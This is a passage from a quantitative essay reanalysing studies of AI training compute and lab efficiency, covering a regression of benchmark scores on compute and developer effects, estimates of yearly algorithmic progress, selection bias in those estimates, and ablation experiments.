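DeepSeek's effect is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is 2.3, so DeepSeek's models score as well as a small developer's models with 2.3 times the compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of about 60. The same calculation for all ten named developers gives these results:

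| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

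### The main results

Because of shared progress, a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of an average model from the last period, which began in July 2024. In the regression, all of this gain on MMLU-Pro had occurred by the middle period. The effect is 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for the following nine months.

Individual models vary much more. Among the ten named developers, a model at the 10th percentile of the residuals would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. The regression has already removed each developer's average, so this spread is between models from the same company. It may come from fine-tuning, specialization or luck, and from improvements over time that a fixed developer effect misses.

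The researchers then used Shapley values to divide the variation in scores. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32%, developer effects for 14%, shared progress for about 7%, and the residual for 47%. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the residual falls to 36%, which leaves 19% for developer effects and shared progress together. When the researchers split these 122 models in half by training compute, the residual is 39% for the models with more compute and 32% for those with less. Developer effects account for 14–34% of the variation, depending on the sample.

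As Lewontin's argument implies, these shares depend on which models are in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Compute is bound to explain a lot when it varies that widely, and it would explain less in a sample of only the current leading models.

The study also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15%. The compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Developer effects contributed 0.8 log-odds to this drop, and shared progress contributed 0.7. With small developers included, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold.

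Repeating the analysis with 785 models on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark gave similar results. Compute contributed 75% of the top score in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress was faster, at 11-fold, and the spread between individual models widened to 186-fold. The researchers suspect that some developers targeted mathematics.

### The 80–90% figure

The result that gets the most attention is about the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), the research group's own announcement, puts it as "80 to 90 percent of performance is explained by scale alone". The paper's abstract refers to performance *differences* at the frontier, which readers could easily take to mean the gap between two leading labs.

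The calculation compares models from different years. It divides the scores of Llama 2 70B, the highest-scoring model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring of the last, among the terms of the equation. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These shares depend on where one sets zero, because neither log-odds nor the logarithm of compute has a natural starting point. The change between the two models, which the paper also reports, is a safer measure. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain, and a poor residual for GPT-4.5 offset some of that contribution.

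The 2.9 depends on the compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is probably several times too high. *Models Table* lists the model at 4.5 trillion parameters. At that size, the study's figure implies nearly 150 trillion tokens of training text, ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3 had. The number of chips and the length of the run, as Epoch AI estimated them, point to between 1.1 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. We can redo the decomposition with that range and keep all the coefficients as they are:

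| Contribution to the gain, in log-odds | Study's compute figure | 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total (parts are rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute's contribution falls to between 67% and 87% of the gain, still the largest part by a wide margin. But GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency shrinks by at least half and nearly disappears at the low end. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP also gives a lower estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores, so using it to explain a benchmark score would be circular.

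Keeping the coefficients fixed is a simplification. Correcting one entry among 809 would hardly change β, but if the compute estimates for most closed models are too high, correcting all of them would make the slope steeper and partly reverse the drop in compute's estimated contribution.

The slope may be too steep for large models, though. In the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, against 1.096 in the smaller half. With the flatter slope and the lower compute range, compute contributes 1.0 to 1.3 of the 2.5, or roughly 40–50%. I wouldn't put much weight on that estimate either, since the larger half has only 61 models and contains most of the badly measured ones. Random errors in compute flatten a regression line because they spread models horizontally without changing their scores. The true slope for large models could be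 anywhere between the two.

The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, the best model of its period in the data, but OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew only 5- to 23-fold, compared with 5,000-fold in the study. A good part of what the decomposition presents as two years of scaling is therefore the gap between Meta and OpenAI in 2023. This supports the claim that compute can explain much of the gap between two labs when one has used 25 times as much as the other. By the study's slope, a 25-fold difference corresponds to 1.1 log-odds.

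If two leading labs differ in compute by only a factor of three, however, the same regression predicts that most of any large gap between their models will come from something else. Tripling compute adds 0.38 log-odds, enough to raise a score from 70% to 77%. The 41-fold spread between models of one company corresponds to 1.27 log-odds, which would raise the same score to 89%.

### What the developer effects say about particular labs

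To compare two companies, one subtracts their effects and converts the difference. OpenAI's effect is larger than DeepSeek's by 0.523, so OpenAI appears to be 4.6 times as efficient. The paper's separate regressions for smaller samples allow the same comparison, with the following results:

| Efficiency ratio | All models | Major developers | Their larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to DeepSeek | 4.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
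| OpenAI to Google | 1.7 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI to Meta | 2.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| Microsoft to DeepSeek | 27 | 18 | 1.3 |

The ratios are unstable across samples. OpenAI is ahead of Google in two samples and behind it in the third. Microsoft's 27-fold advantage over DeepSeek nearly disappears among larger models, which suggests that it comes from Microsoft's small models and would be of little use in predicting how the company would do at the frontier.

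The effects for the closed labs are also very imprecise. A standard error measures how far off an estimate is likely to be by chance, and the true value should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. For OpenAI that range runs from −0.55 to 2.16, which means it could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to about 550 times as efficient. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are just as wide, so the regression can't show that any of the three has an advantage over a small developer or over the other two.

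Part of this uncertainty would cancel if the three labs were compared with each other. Their models used far more compute than the small developers' models that serve as the baseline, so a slight error in the slope causes a large error in each lab's estimated effect, in the same direction for all three. The estimated effects are close together, and Anthropic's and xAI's differ by a factor of only 1.5. But these labs have few models in the data, and nearly all their compute figures are guesses that may be off by a different factor for each lab.

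The small standard errors are suspect for a different reason. The study groups errors by developer, a common precaution when models from one company resemble each other, but this works badly for a term that applies to only one developer. Each named developer's residuals average to zero by construction, so the scatter among its own models barely affects the standard error. Nvidia's standard error of 0.070 is hard to believe when models from the same company typically differ by several times that amount.

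Wrong inputs may have distorted DeepSeek's developer effect. The study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 18 times too high. That figure matches what the formula gives when applied to the model's total parameters. *Models Table* lists total parameters for every mixture-of-experts model, so the same error probably affects other models. DeepSeek relies on this architecture more than most of the companies in the sample, so its last place in the ranking may be an artifact of the error.

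An exercise by Epoch AI gives some independent evidence of this. To test how well benchmark scores predict compute, Epoch left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the actual figure, so the model had used far less compute than its scores implied. The estimate for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low. By this measure DeepSeek was more efficient than Meta, whereas the regression puts Meta ahead by a factor of two.

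A direct comparison of GPT-4.5 with DeepSeek-V3 also contradicts the developer effects. Their scores, 84.6% and 73.2%, are 0.70 log-odds apart, which at the study's slope corresponds to about 8 times the effective compute. With the more credible compute figures, GPT-4.5 used between 33 and 148 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. So DeepSeek's recipe looks 4 to 19 times as efficient as OpenAI's, whereas the developer effects put OpenAI ahead by a factor of 4.6 on average. With the flatter slope for large models, DeepSeek's advantage shrinks to between 1 and 5 times. With either slope, compute can account for the whole gap between the two models' scores.

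### What "secret sauce" includes

Even a precise estimate of the developer effect would not isolate the contribution of algorithms. Mertens and colleagues define this effect to include high-quality datasets, fine-tuning methods, engineering skill and teacher models. A lab could have a large effect because its researchers found a better optimizer, or because it trained on the outputs of a bigger model.

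The second explanation fits Nvidia, which has the largest effect. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and then training what remained to imitate the original. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP corresponds to training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, so it seems to leave out the compute used to train the original. Microsoft's effect probably has a similar source, since its small Phi models learned largely from text that stronger models had generated. As with any distillation, these savings are weak evidence of which lab could build the better large model.

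The choice of benchmark affects the ranking too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension captures most of the variation in scores across many tests. Some of the remaining variation is specific to a developer. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, have a characteristic profile of strengths and weaknesses, apparently by design. The essay also considers whether AI abilities are largely unrelated and improve together only because developers work on all of them. If so, a lab that focused on coding and neglected academic multiple-choice questions would look inefficient on MMLU-Pro, even if its methods were as good as anyone's.

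The equation also assigns each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, so a lab that leads for six months and then loses its lead will appear to have a small advantage throughout. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how labs can lose an advantage when researchers gossip or change employers, or when competitors reconstruct a method from public hints once they know that it works. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

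### The robustness checks

The results changed little when the researchers varied the regression. They replaced the three periods with quarters and then with a smooth trend in months, in case companies that released most of their models late in a period were getting credit for the field's progress. They also changed the shape of the curve that links compute to scores, and added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the named developers.

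The paper also tests whether the slope changed over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the standard errors on the changes are nearly 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper fairly concludes that it has no evidence of a changing slope, though the data couldn't rule out a moderate change. If newer methods work better at larger scale, the slope should rise over time, and assuming a constant slope would attribute some of the methods' benefit to compute.

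The check most relevant to closed labs excludes the third-party estimates. This removes GPT-4.5 and makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then contributes 1.5 log-odds to the gain since Llama 2 70B. The table reports a total gain of 2.5, but that figure seems to be left over from the GPT-4.5 comparison, because the scores in the table are 1.8 log-odds apart (and the listed contributions add up to only 1.2). If the total is 1.8, compute still accounts for about 80% of the gain, which seems to strongly support the original result.

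This version uses the inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3. Counting only active parameters, the model used about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute contributes 0.5 of the 1.8, or a little over a quarter. The rest would come from shared progress, DeepSeek's own methods and data, or the stronger model that helped train it. With the inputs corrected, the two versions of the frontier comparison disagree, because compute accounts for most of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 but much less of the gain from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. I think the broad finding that more compute reliably raises scores still holds, but the 80–90% figure depends on which model is at the top.

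The other checks change the equation but use the same data, so they can't detect a compute figure that is wrong for a whole company. They also can't correct for the models that labs chose not to release.

### A later regression

A second 2026 study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, uses much of the same leaderboard data but estimates what the best developers can get out of a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined about 5,000 existing results with results from more than 2,000 models they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

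They fitted the curve to models from one period, usually three months, and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the proportion of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. This agrees with the MIT regression, which found no shared progress on MMLU-Pro over roughly the same months and more progress on MATH overall. The results agree partly because the studies share data, and a few months is a short test of whether a curve holds.

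The difference between base and fine-tuned models is more useful for comparing rival labs. Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, but they were far below it on MATH and an instruction-following test, so post-training made most of the difference on those two. The MIT study based its main results on MMLU-Pro, where post-training adds relatively little. A ranking of labs by mathematical ability would depend much more on their post-training recipes.

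Zhang and colleagues also found that, although the upper limit on scores rises steadily with compute, base models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less. When the researchers ignored compute and used the same limit for every model, their prediction error for the following period was only about a quarter higher. The study has no developer terms, so it can't show which labs come closest to the limit. The researchers state that they don't claim compute is the only driver.

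### Adding reasoning models

Neither study provides much evidence about the models that now lead. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because their data don't record the computation a model does while it answers. When they included the ten, the share of variation attributed to each factor stayed the same. Progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

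Newer models would probably change the result more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor and still made it better at coding and search. It roughly estimates that reasoning training cuts the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by a factor of ten. For illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

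In the MIT equation, compute would contribute negatively to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so the other terms would have to account for more than the whole improvement. OpenAI's developer effect couldn't account for any of it, since it is the same for both models. If rivals had adopted reasoning training by then, the period effect would capture most of the gain. Otherwise, the gain would end up in the residual. The regression would handle a real but temporary OpenAI lead worst, because it has no term for one.

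Even before GPT-5, the models with the most compute weren't necessarily the best. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 and didn't clearly beat the best models from other labs.

A regression suited to current models would need separate terms for pre-training compute, reasoning training and compute used when answering, along with developer effects that can change from year to year. The inputs are harder to get than they were in 2025, and even the sizes of the leading models are guesswork. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on LessWrong, tries to infer them from how many facts a model can recall, using 37 mixture-of-experts models for calibration. Its estimates range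 from 9 to 33 trillion parameters for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 2.6 to 10.4 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, depending on the penalty for wrong answers. *Models Table* lists both at 3 trillion.

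## Efficiency trends over time and what they imply for rivals

The compute needed for any fixed level of performance falls every year as methods and data improve. A lab that matches a leader's result some months later should therefore need less compute than the leader did, even if its researchers are no better. Before crediting such a lab with a superior recipe, one has to work out how much it should have saved anyway:

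expected saving = (yearly factor)^(lag in years)

Chinese models have trailed US models by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the compute requirement falls to a third each year, a seven-month lag should reduce it by a factor of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9. The table adds other rates, along with the shortest and longest lags Epoch AI found.

| Yearly factor | Saving after 4 months | Saving after 7 months | Saving after 14 months |
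|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4× | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| 10 | 2.2× | 3.8× | 15× |
| 50 | 3.7× | 9.8× | 96× |

Suppose a rival matches a seven-month-old model with a fifth of its compute. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the rival's recipe is 2.6 times as efficient as the trend predicts, which would be impressive. At 10-fold a year, it is 1.3 times as efficient as predicted, a difference too small to detect with outside compute estimates. At 50-fold, it is only half as efficient as predicted. The rival is ahead of the trend only if yearly improvement is below about 16-fold.

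The formula also works in reverse. If two labs have equally good recipes but one has a tenth of the compute, that lab should match the leader's result after 25 months if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, 12 months if it improves 10-fold, and seven months if it improves 50-fold. So a seven-month lag could reflect a twofold shortage of compute at the slowest of these rates or a tenfold shortage at the fastest, even if the labs' work is equally good.

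### The calculation for DeepSeek-V3

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a new model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which should halve the expected cost. V3 would therefore be "on trend" if it cost about an eighth as much as the US models.

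That figure assumes a lag of about a year. Amodei's account of the training dates puts V3 seven to ten months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with that lag the formula gives a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times. Doubling that to allow for V3's weaker performance gives 4.5 to 6.3 times. Amodei put the cost of Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and DeepSeek's GPU-hours come to $5.6 million. V3 was therefore on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, and somewhat ahead if it cost $50 million.

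Amodei had an interest in the answer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and his essay argued for restricting chip exports to China. But he also knew what Sonnet had cost. Epoch AI estimates 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet, a figure it labels "speculative", and 3.4 × 10^24 for V3, a ratio of 8. Under the same assumptions about errors as before, that ratio could be off by a factor of about 37 either way, so it is too uncertain to show whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend.

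### Estimates of the yearly factor

The usual figure of 3 comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used the loss of each model on standard texts, mainly from Wikipedia and the Wall Street Journal-based Penn Treebank, and fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. One term is the error from the model's limited size, and the other is the error from its limited training text. A newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more training text, and these equivalent amounts grow at rates g and h respectively. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so each year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(g+h).

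On this estimate, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, still gives a range of 2 to 6 based on this study. But the researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and when they pooled the ten that predicted best, the interval for the halving time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which is a yearly factor of between 1.6 and about 250.

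Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also caution that their method can't give reliable results for short periods, and the lag in question is only seven months. Progress is uneven, so any particular seven months may include a breakthrough or hardly any progress at all. They estimate that the transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. The study also leaves out post-training, which accounts for much of the recent improvement.

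In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues used their combined capability scale instead of loss. With the average slope k from the Llama models, they calculated the recipe quality b of every other model, and then measured how fast b rose among the best models. It rose by 0.297 units a year, so the yearly factor is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small change in it matters a great deal. The slope from Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. The researchers also tried other methods on much the same data:

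| Method | Yearly factor | Expected saving after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One slope fitted to all models, progress among the most capable | 2.7 | 1.8× |
| Slope from the Llama models, progress among the most capable | 6 | 2.8× |
| Slope from the Llama models, progress among those with the best recipes | 9 | 3.6× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 | 3.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 5.7× |

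Direct comparison is the simplest of these methods. One picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models in it that used less compute than any earlier model in the band, and draws a line through them. Results ranged from 2 to 400 across bands, with a median of 10.

Aaron Scher applied the same idea to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and drew a line for each of several score thresholds. The median line implies a yearly factor of 16. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted more implies about 60. After also considering other studies, Scher settled on 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

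One of Scher's thresholds gave a factor of about 30,000, which is not believable as a rate of progress. The method is vulnerable to such results because it selects the models with the lowest estimated compute, so any models whose compute was underestimated are the most likely to end up on the line.

A comparison within one company also gives a high rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly an eleventh of the training compute, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 46 times a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so the extra compute needed to run it offset some of the saving in training.

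Some estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, argues that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the better division of compute published in 2022. One of its examples is nanochat, a small open project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 for about one six-hundredth of the cost. The essay attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to algorithms, 2.5 to engineering optimizations and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, these gains combine to about 100-fold over seven years, or only 1.9-fold a year.

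The low rate for GPT-2 and the high rates for recent models may both be right. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI found that the choice of benchmark and threshold could change the estimated rate about tenfold. If the threshold is easy, an early model could have reached it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little compute. If the threshold is hard, an early model might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the improvement. To judge a rival, one should therefore use a rate estimated near the performance level it has just reached.

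Anson Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the published estimates of efficiency gains for Epoch AI in February 2026. With their error ranges, the estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Across that interval, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 1.5 to 9.8 over seven months, so a rival using two-thirds of the leader's compute and one using a tenth could both be in line with the trend.

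Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper from August, cites a range of 3 to 60. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled several estimates close to 3, including one based on the prices of open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. It warns against using raw prices, which have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year at fixed capability. Those declines also reflect hardware, pricing decisions and small models distilled from large ones, so a rival's low price is poor evidence of an efficient training recipe.

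### Matching an old result and advancing the frontier

Scher's estimate is for catching up to a level that another lab has already reached, and that rate may well be higher than the rate for advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is attainable and may know some of the methods. It can also train on outputs from the model it is trying to match, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In their regression, Mertens and colleagues also found the largest efficiency gains below the frontier.

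A follower's saving also depends on how efficiently the leader used compute. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores higher on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If these estimates are roughly right, Anthropic had a more efficient recipe than xAI. A trend line through the two models would wrongly show this difference between labs as a tenfold improvement in the state of the art in one week.

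Ho, Denain and colleagues give an even more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Such pairs are easy to spot and remove, but milder versions of the problem can affect any trend line that connects models from different labs. A rival that matched Grok 3 with little compute might look very efficient by that comparison but quite ordinary compared with Claude.

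The comparison can also become circular. If DeepSeek's models are among the cheapest at their level, they help determine the slope of the trend, so checking whether DeepSeek is on trend partly compares the company with itself. A fair test would calculate the trend without the lab being tested, though that leaves even fewer models to work with.

Even if the trend is sound and a rival is exactly on it, better recipes alone would not let the rival keep pace with the frontier. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better recipes alone would have added about 0.30. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the average slope, this adds 0.168 × log(5), or 0.27. The sum is close to the observed gain, so compute and recipes seem to have contributed about equally to the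 frontier's progress.

A rival seven months behind the leader is then 0.32 units behind. If the rival is on a trend of 6-fold efficiency gains a year, it matched the leader's old model with 2.8 times less compute than the leader used. To match the leader's current model, it would need nearly 7 times as much compute as it used. If the leader is on trend too, the two labs have equally good recipes today, and compute explains the whole current gap. This conclusion fails if the rival saved its compute by distillation, because distillation saves compute only up to the teacher's level.

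### How differences between labs bias the trend

The equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues does not account for differences between labs. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this omission can bias the estimated rate of progress as well as add noise to it.

The argument is easiest to follow if the model is so large that only the amount of text limits its performance. Taking logarithms, and adding a term for each lab's hidden quality, gives

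log(loss) = constant − β × log(tokens) − c × years − β × hidden quality

Here β is the benefit of more text and c is the benefit of a later date. Efficiency grows at a rate of c ÷ β, the amount of extra text that would have helped as much as a year's progress. The last term, hidden quality, covers whatever makes one lab's methods better than another's in the same year. Researchers have no data on it, so they leave it out when they fit the equation.

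Leaving out hidden quality does no harm if it is unrelated to the amount of text. But labs choose how much to train after seeing how well their methods work, perhaps in smaller experiments. Suppose labs with better methods also use more text. Their loss is low for both reasons, but the fitted equation attributes the whole effect to text, so β comes out too high. Datasets have also grown over the years, so the equation attributes some of the improvement over time to text as well, and c comes out too low. Both errors make c ÷ β too small, so the estimate understates progress.

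If labs with better methods use less text, the errors reverse and the estimate overstates progress. Whitfill's proof requires that this negative relationship not be too strong. Either pattern is plausible. A company with excellent researchers may also have the best system for collecting data, but a company that can beat its competitors with a modest training run has less reason to pay for a huge one. Whitfill gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic releasing a better model than xAI with much less data.

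To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true data-efficiency growth rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was only 16.5% when hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much the simulated labs differ, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

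Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias caused the entire difference, the growth rate would be too high by a factor of about nine. A yearly factor of 2.7 is a growth rate of 0.99 on a natural logarithmic scale, and dividing that rate by nine gives 0.11, or a yearly factor of 1.12. If this correction applied to the whole trend, a rival seven months behind would be expected to save only about 6% of the compute. Almost any lab that matched an old model with half the compute would then have an exceptional recipe.

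The bias is probably not that large. The experiments allow for a floor below which the loss cannot fall, since no model can predict text perfectly, but the 2024 study's preferred equation does not. Leaving out the floor lowers β by making the loss seem less sensitive to the amount of text, but it also makes the loss seem less sensitive to the date in the same proportion, so the ratio c ÷ β stays about the same. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that adding a floor hardly changed their halving time. Whitfill also acknowledges that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

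In the Epoch AI review, Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. He still thought that progress of several times a year was likely, because different methods point to it. But the objection applies to almost any estimate from existing models, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho also compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. They used the same amount of training compute, but the newer one did far better on the academic test MMLU, which implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. This is better evidence against Whitfill's objection because both models come from one lab. However, it is only one comparison, and the newer model may have learned from a larger one.

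The *Rosetta Stone* method avoids part of the problem by taking its slope from models that share a recipe. The ordinary regression on compute and date gave a factor of 20, which implies a slope of about 0.12, while the Llama models gave an average slope of 0.168 and a factor of 6. The regression slope may therefore be too low, as one would expect if labs with better recipes used less compute. But the slope for Llama 3.1 alone was also 0.12, so the difference could be chance.

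The developer effects in the regression by Mertens and colleagues also help, because they remove lasting differences between labs. The regression's shared progress was 7.5-fold over roughly 19 months, measured between the midpoints of its first and last periods. That is a 3- to 4-fold gain per year, though the study's fixed developer effects and faulty compute figures limit this estimate too.

Removing the bias requires varying compute and algorithms independently of each other. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign them at random. The alternative is what economists call an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute a lab uses without affecting the quality of its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, but only if the shortage didn't push the lab's researchers to find methods that use less compute. Export controls are a doubtful instrument for the same reason.

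The labs could provide the most useful data themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they report how much less compute they need each year for the same performance. Accurate figures could require the expensive training of extra models that a lab would never release, but according to the paper, partial figures from existing runs should still be informative. A lab that trained models with its old and new recipes at several amounts of compute would know its own rate of progress without comparing itself with anyone. If two labs published such results on the same tests, outsiders could compare their recipes directly instead of relying on an industry-wide trend.

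## Training experiments that isolate algorithms

Regressions and trend lines rely on models that labs trained for their own purposes, so a lab's methods and its compute vary together. In a training experiment, the researcher chooses both. In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces one ingredient of the training recipe, keeps everything else the same and trains the model again. If the result gets worse, the ingredient was helping, at least in that recipe and at that size.

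### From a change in loss to an efficiency factor

An ablation usually produces a small change in loss, which means little until one converts it into compute. The developer first trains the unchanged recipe at several sizes and fits a curve to the results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer of open-weight models, uses a curve of this form:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c

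C is training compute, c is the floor on the loss, and b describes how quickly the loss approaches that floor. The efficiency factor is the compute at which this curve reaches the changed model's loss, divided by the compute the changed model used.

For example, take a floor of 1.9 and a b of 0.094. Suppose the unchanged model reaches a loss of 3.00 and the changed one reaches 2.95 with the same compute. The distance to the floor has shrunk from 1.10 to 1.05, so the efficiency factor is

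(1.10 ÷ 1.05)^(1 ÷ 0.094) ≈ 1.64

In this example, a drop in loss of less than 2% is worth 64% more compute, so small random differences in loss can also look like sizeable changes in compute efficiency. Two runs of the same recipe differ slightly because they start from different random numbers. Reflection AI treats any change in compute efficiency of up to 5% as noise, which here corresponds to a difference in loss of 0.005.

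### Removing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses ablations to check the trend estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. If the trend is right, researchers should be able to find the improvements that add up to it.

The researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text, and swapped single components for alternatives, mostly older ones. After each swap they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

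| Newer component | Its job | Alternative | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's calculation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Normalization afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Sets a separate step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
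| SwiGLU | Transforms intermediate results within a layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | A simpler form of normalization | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the training steps over time | Other schedules | under 1.05 |

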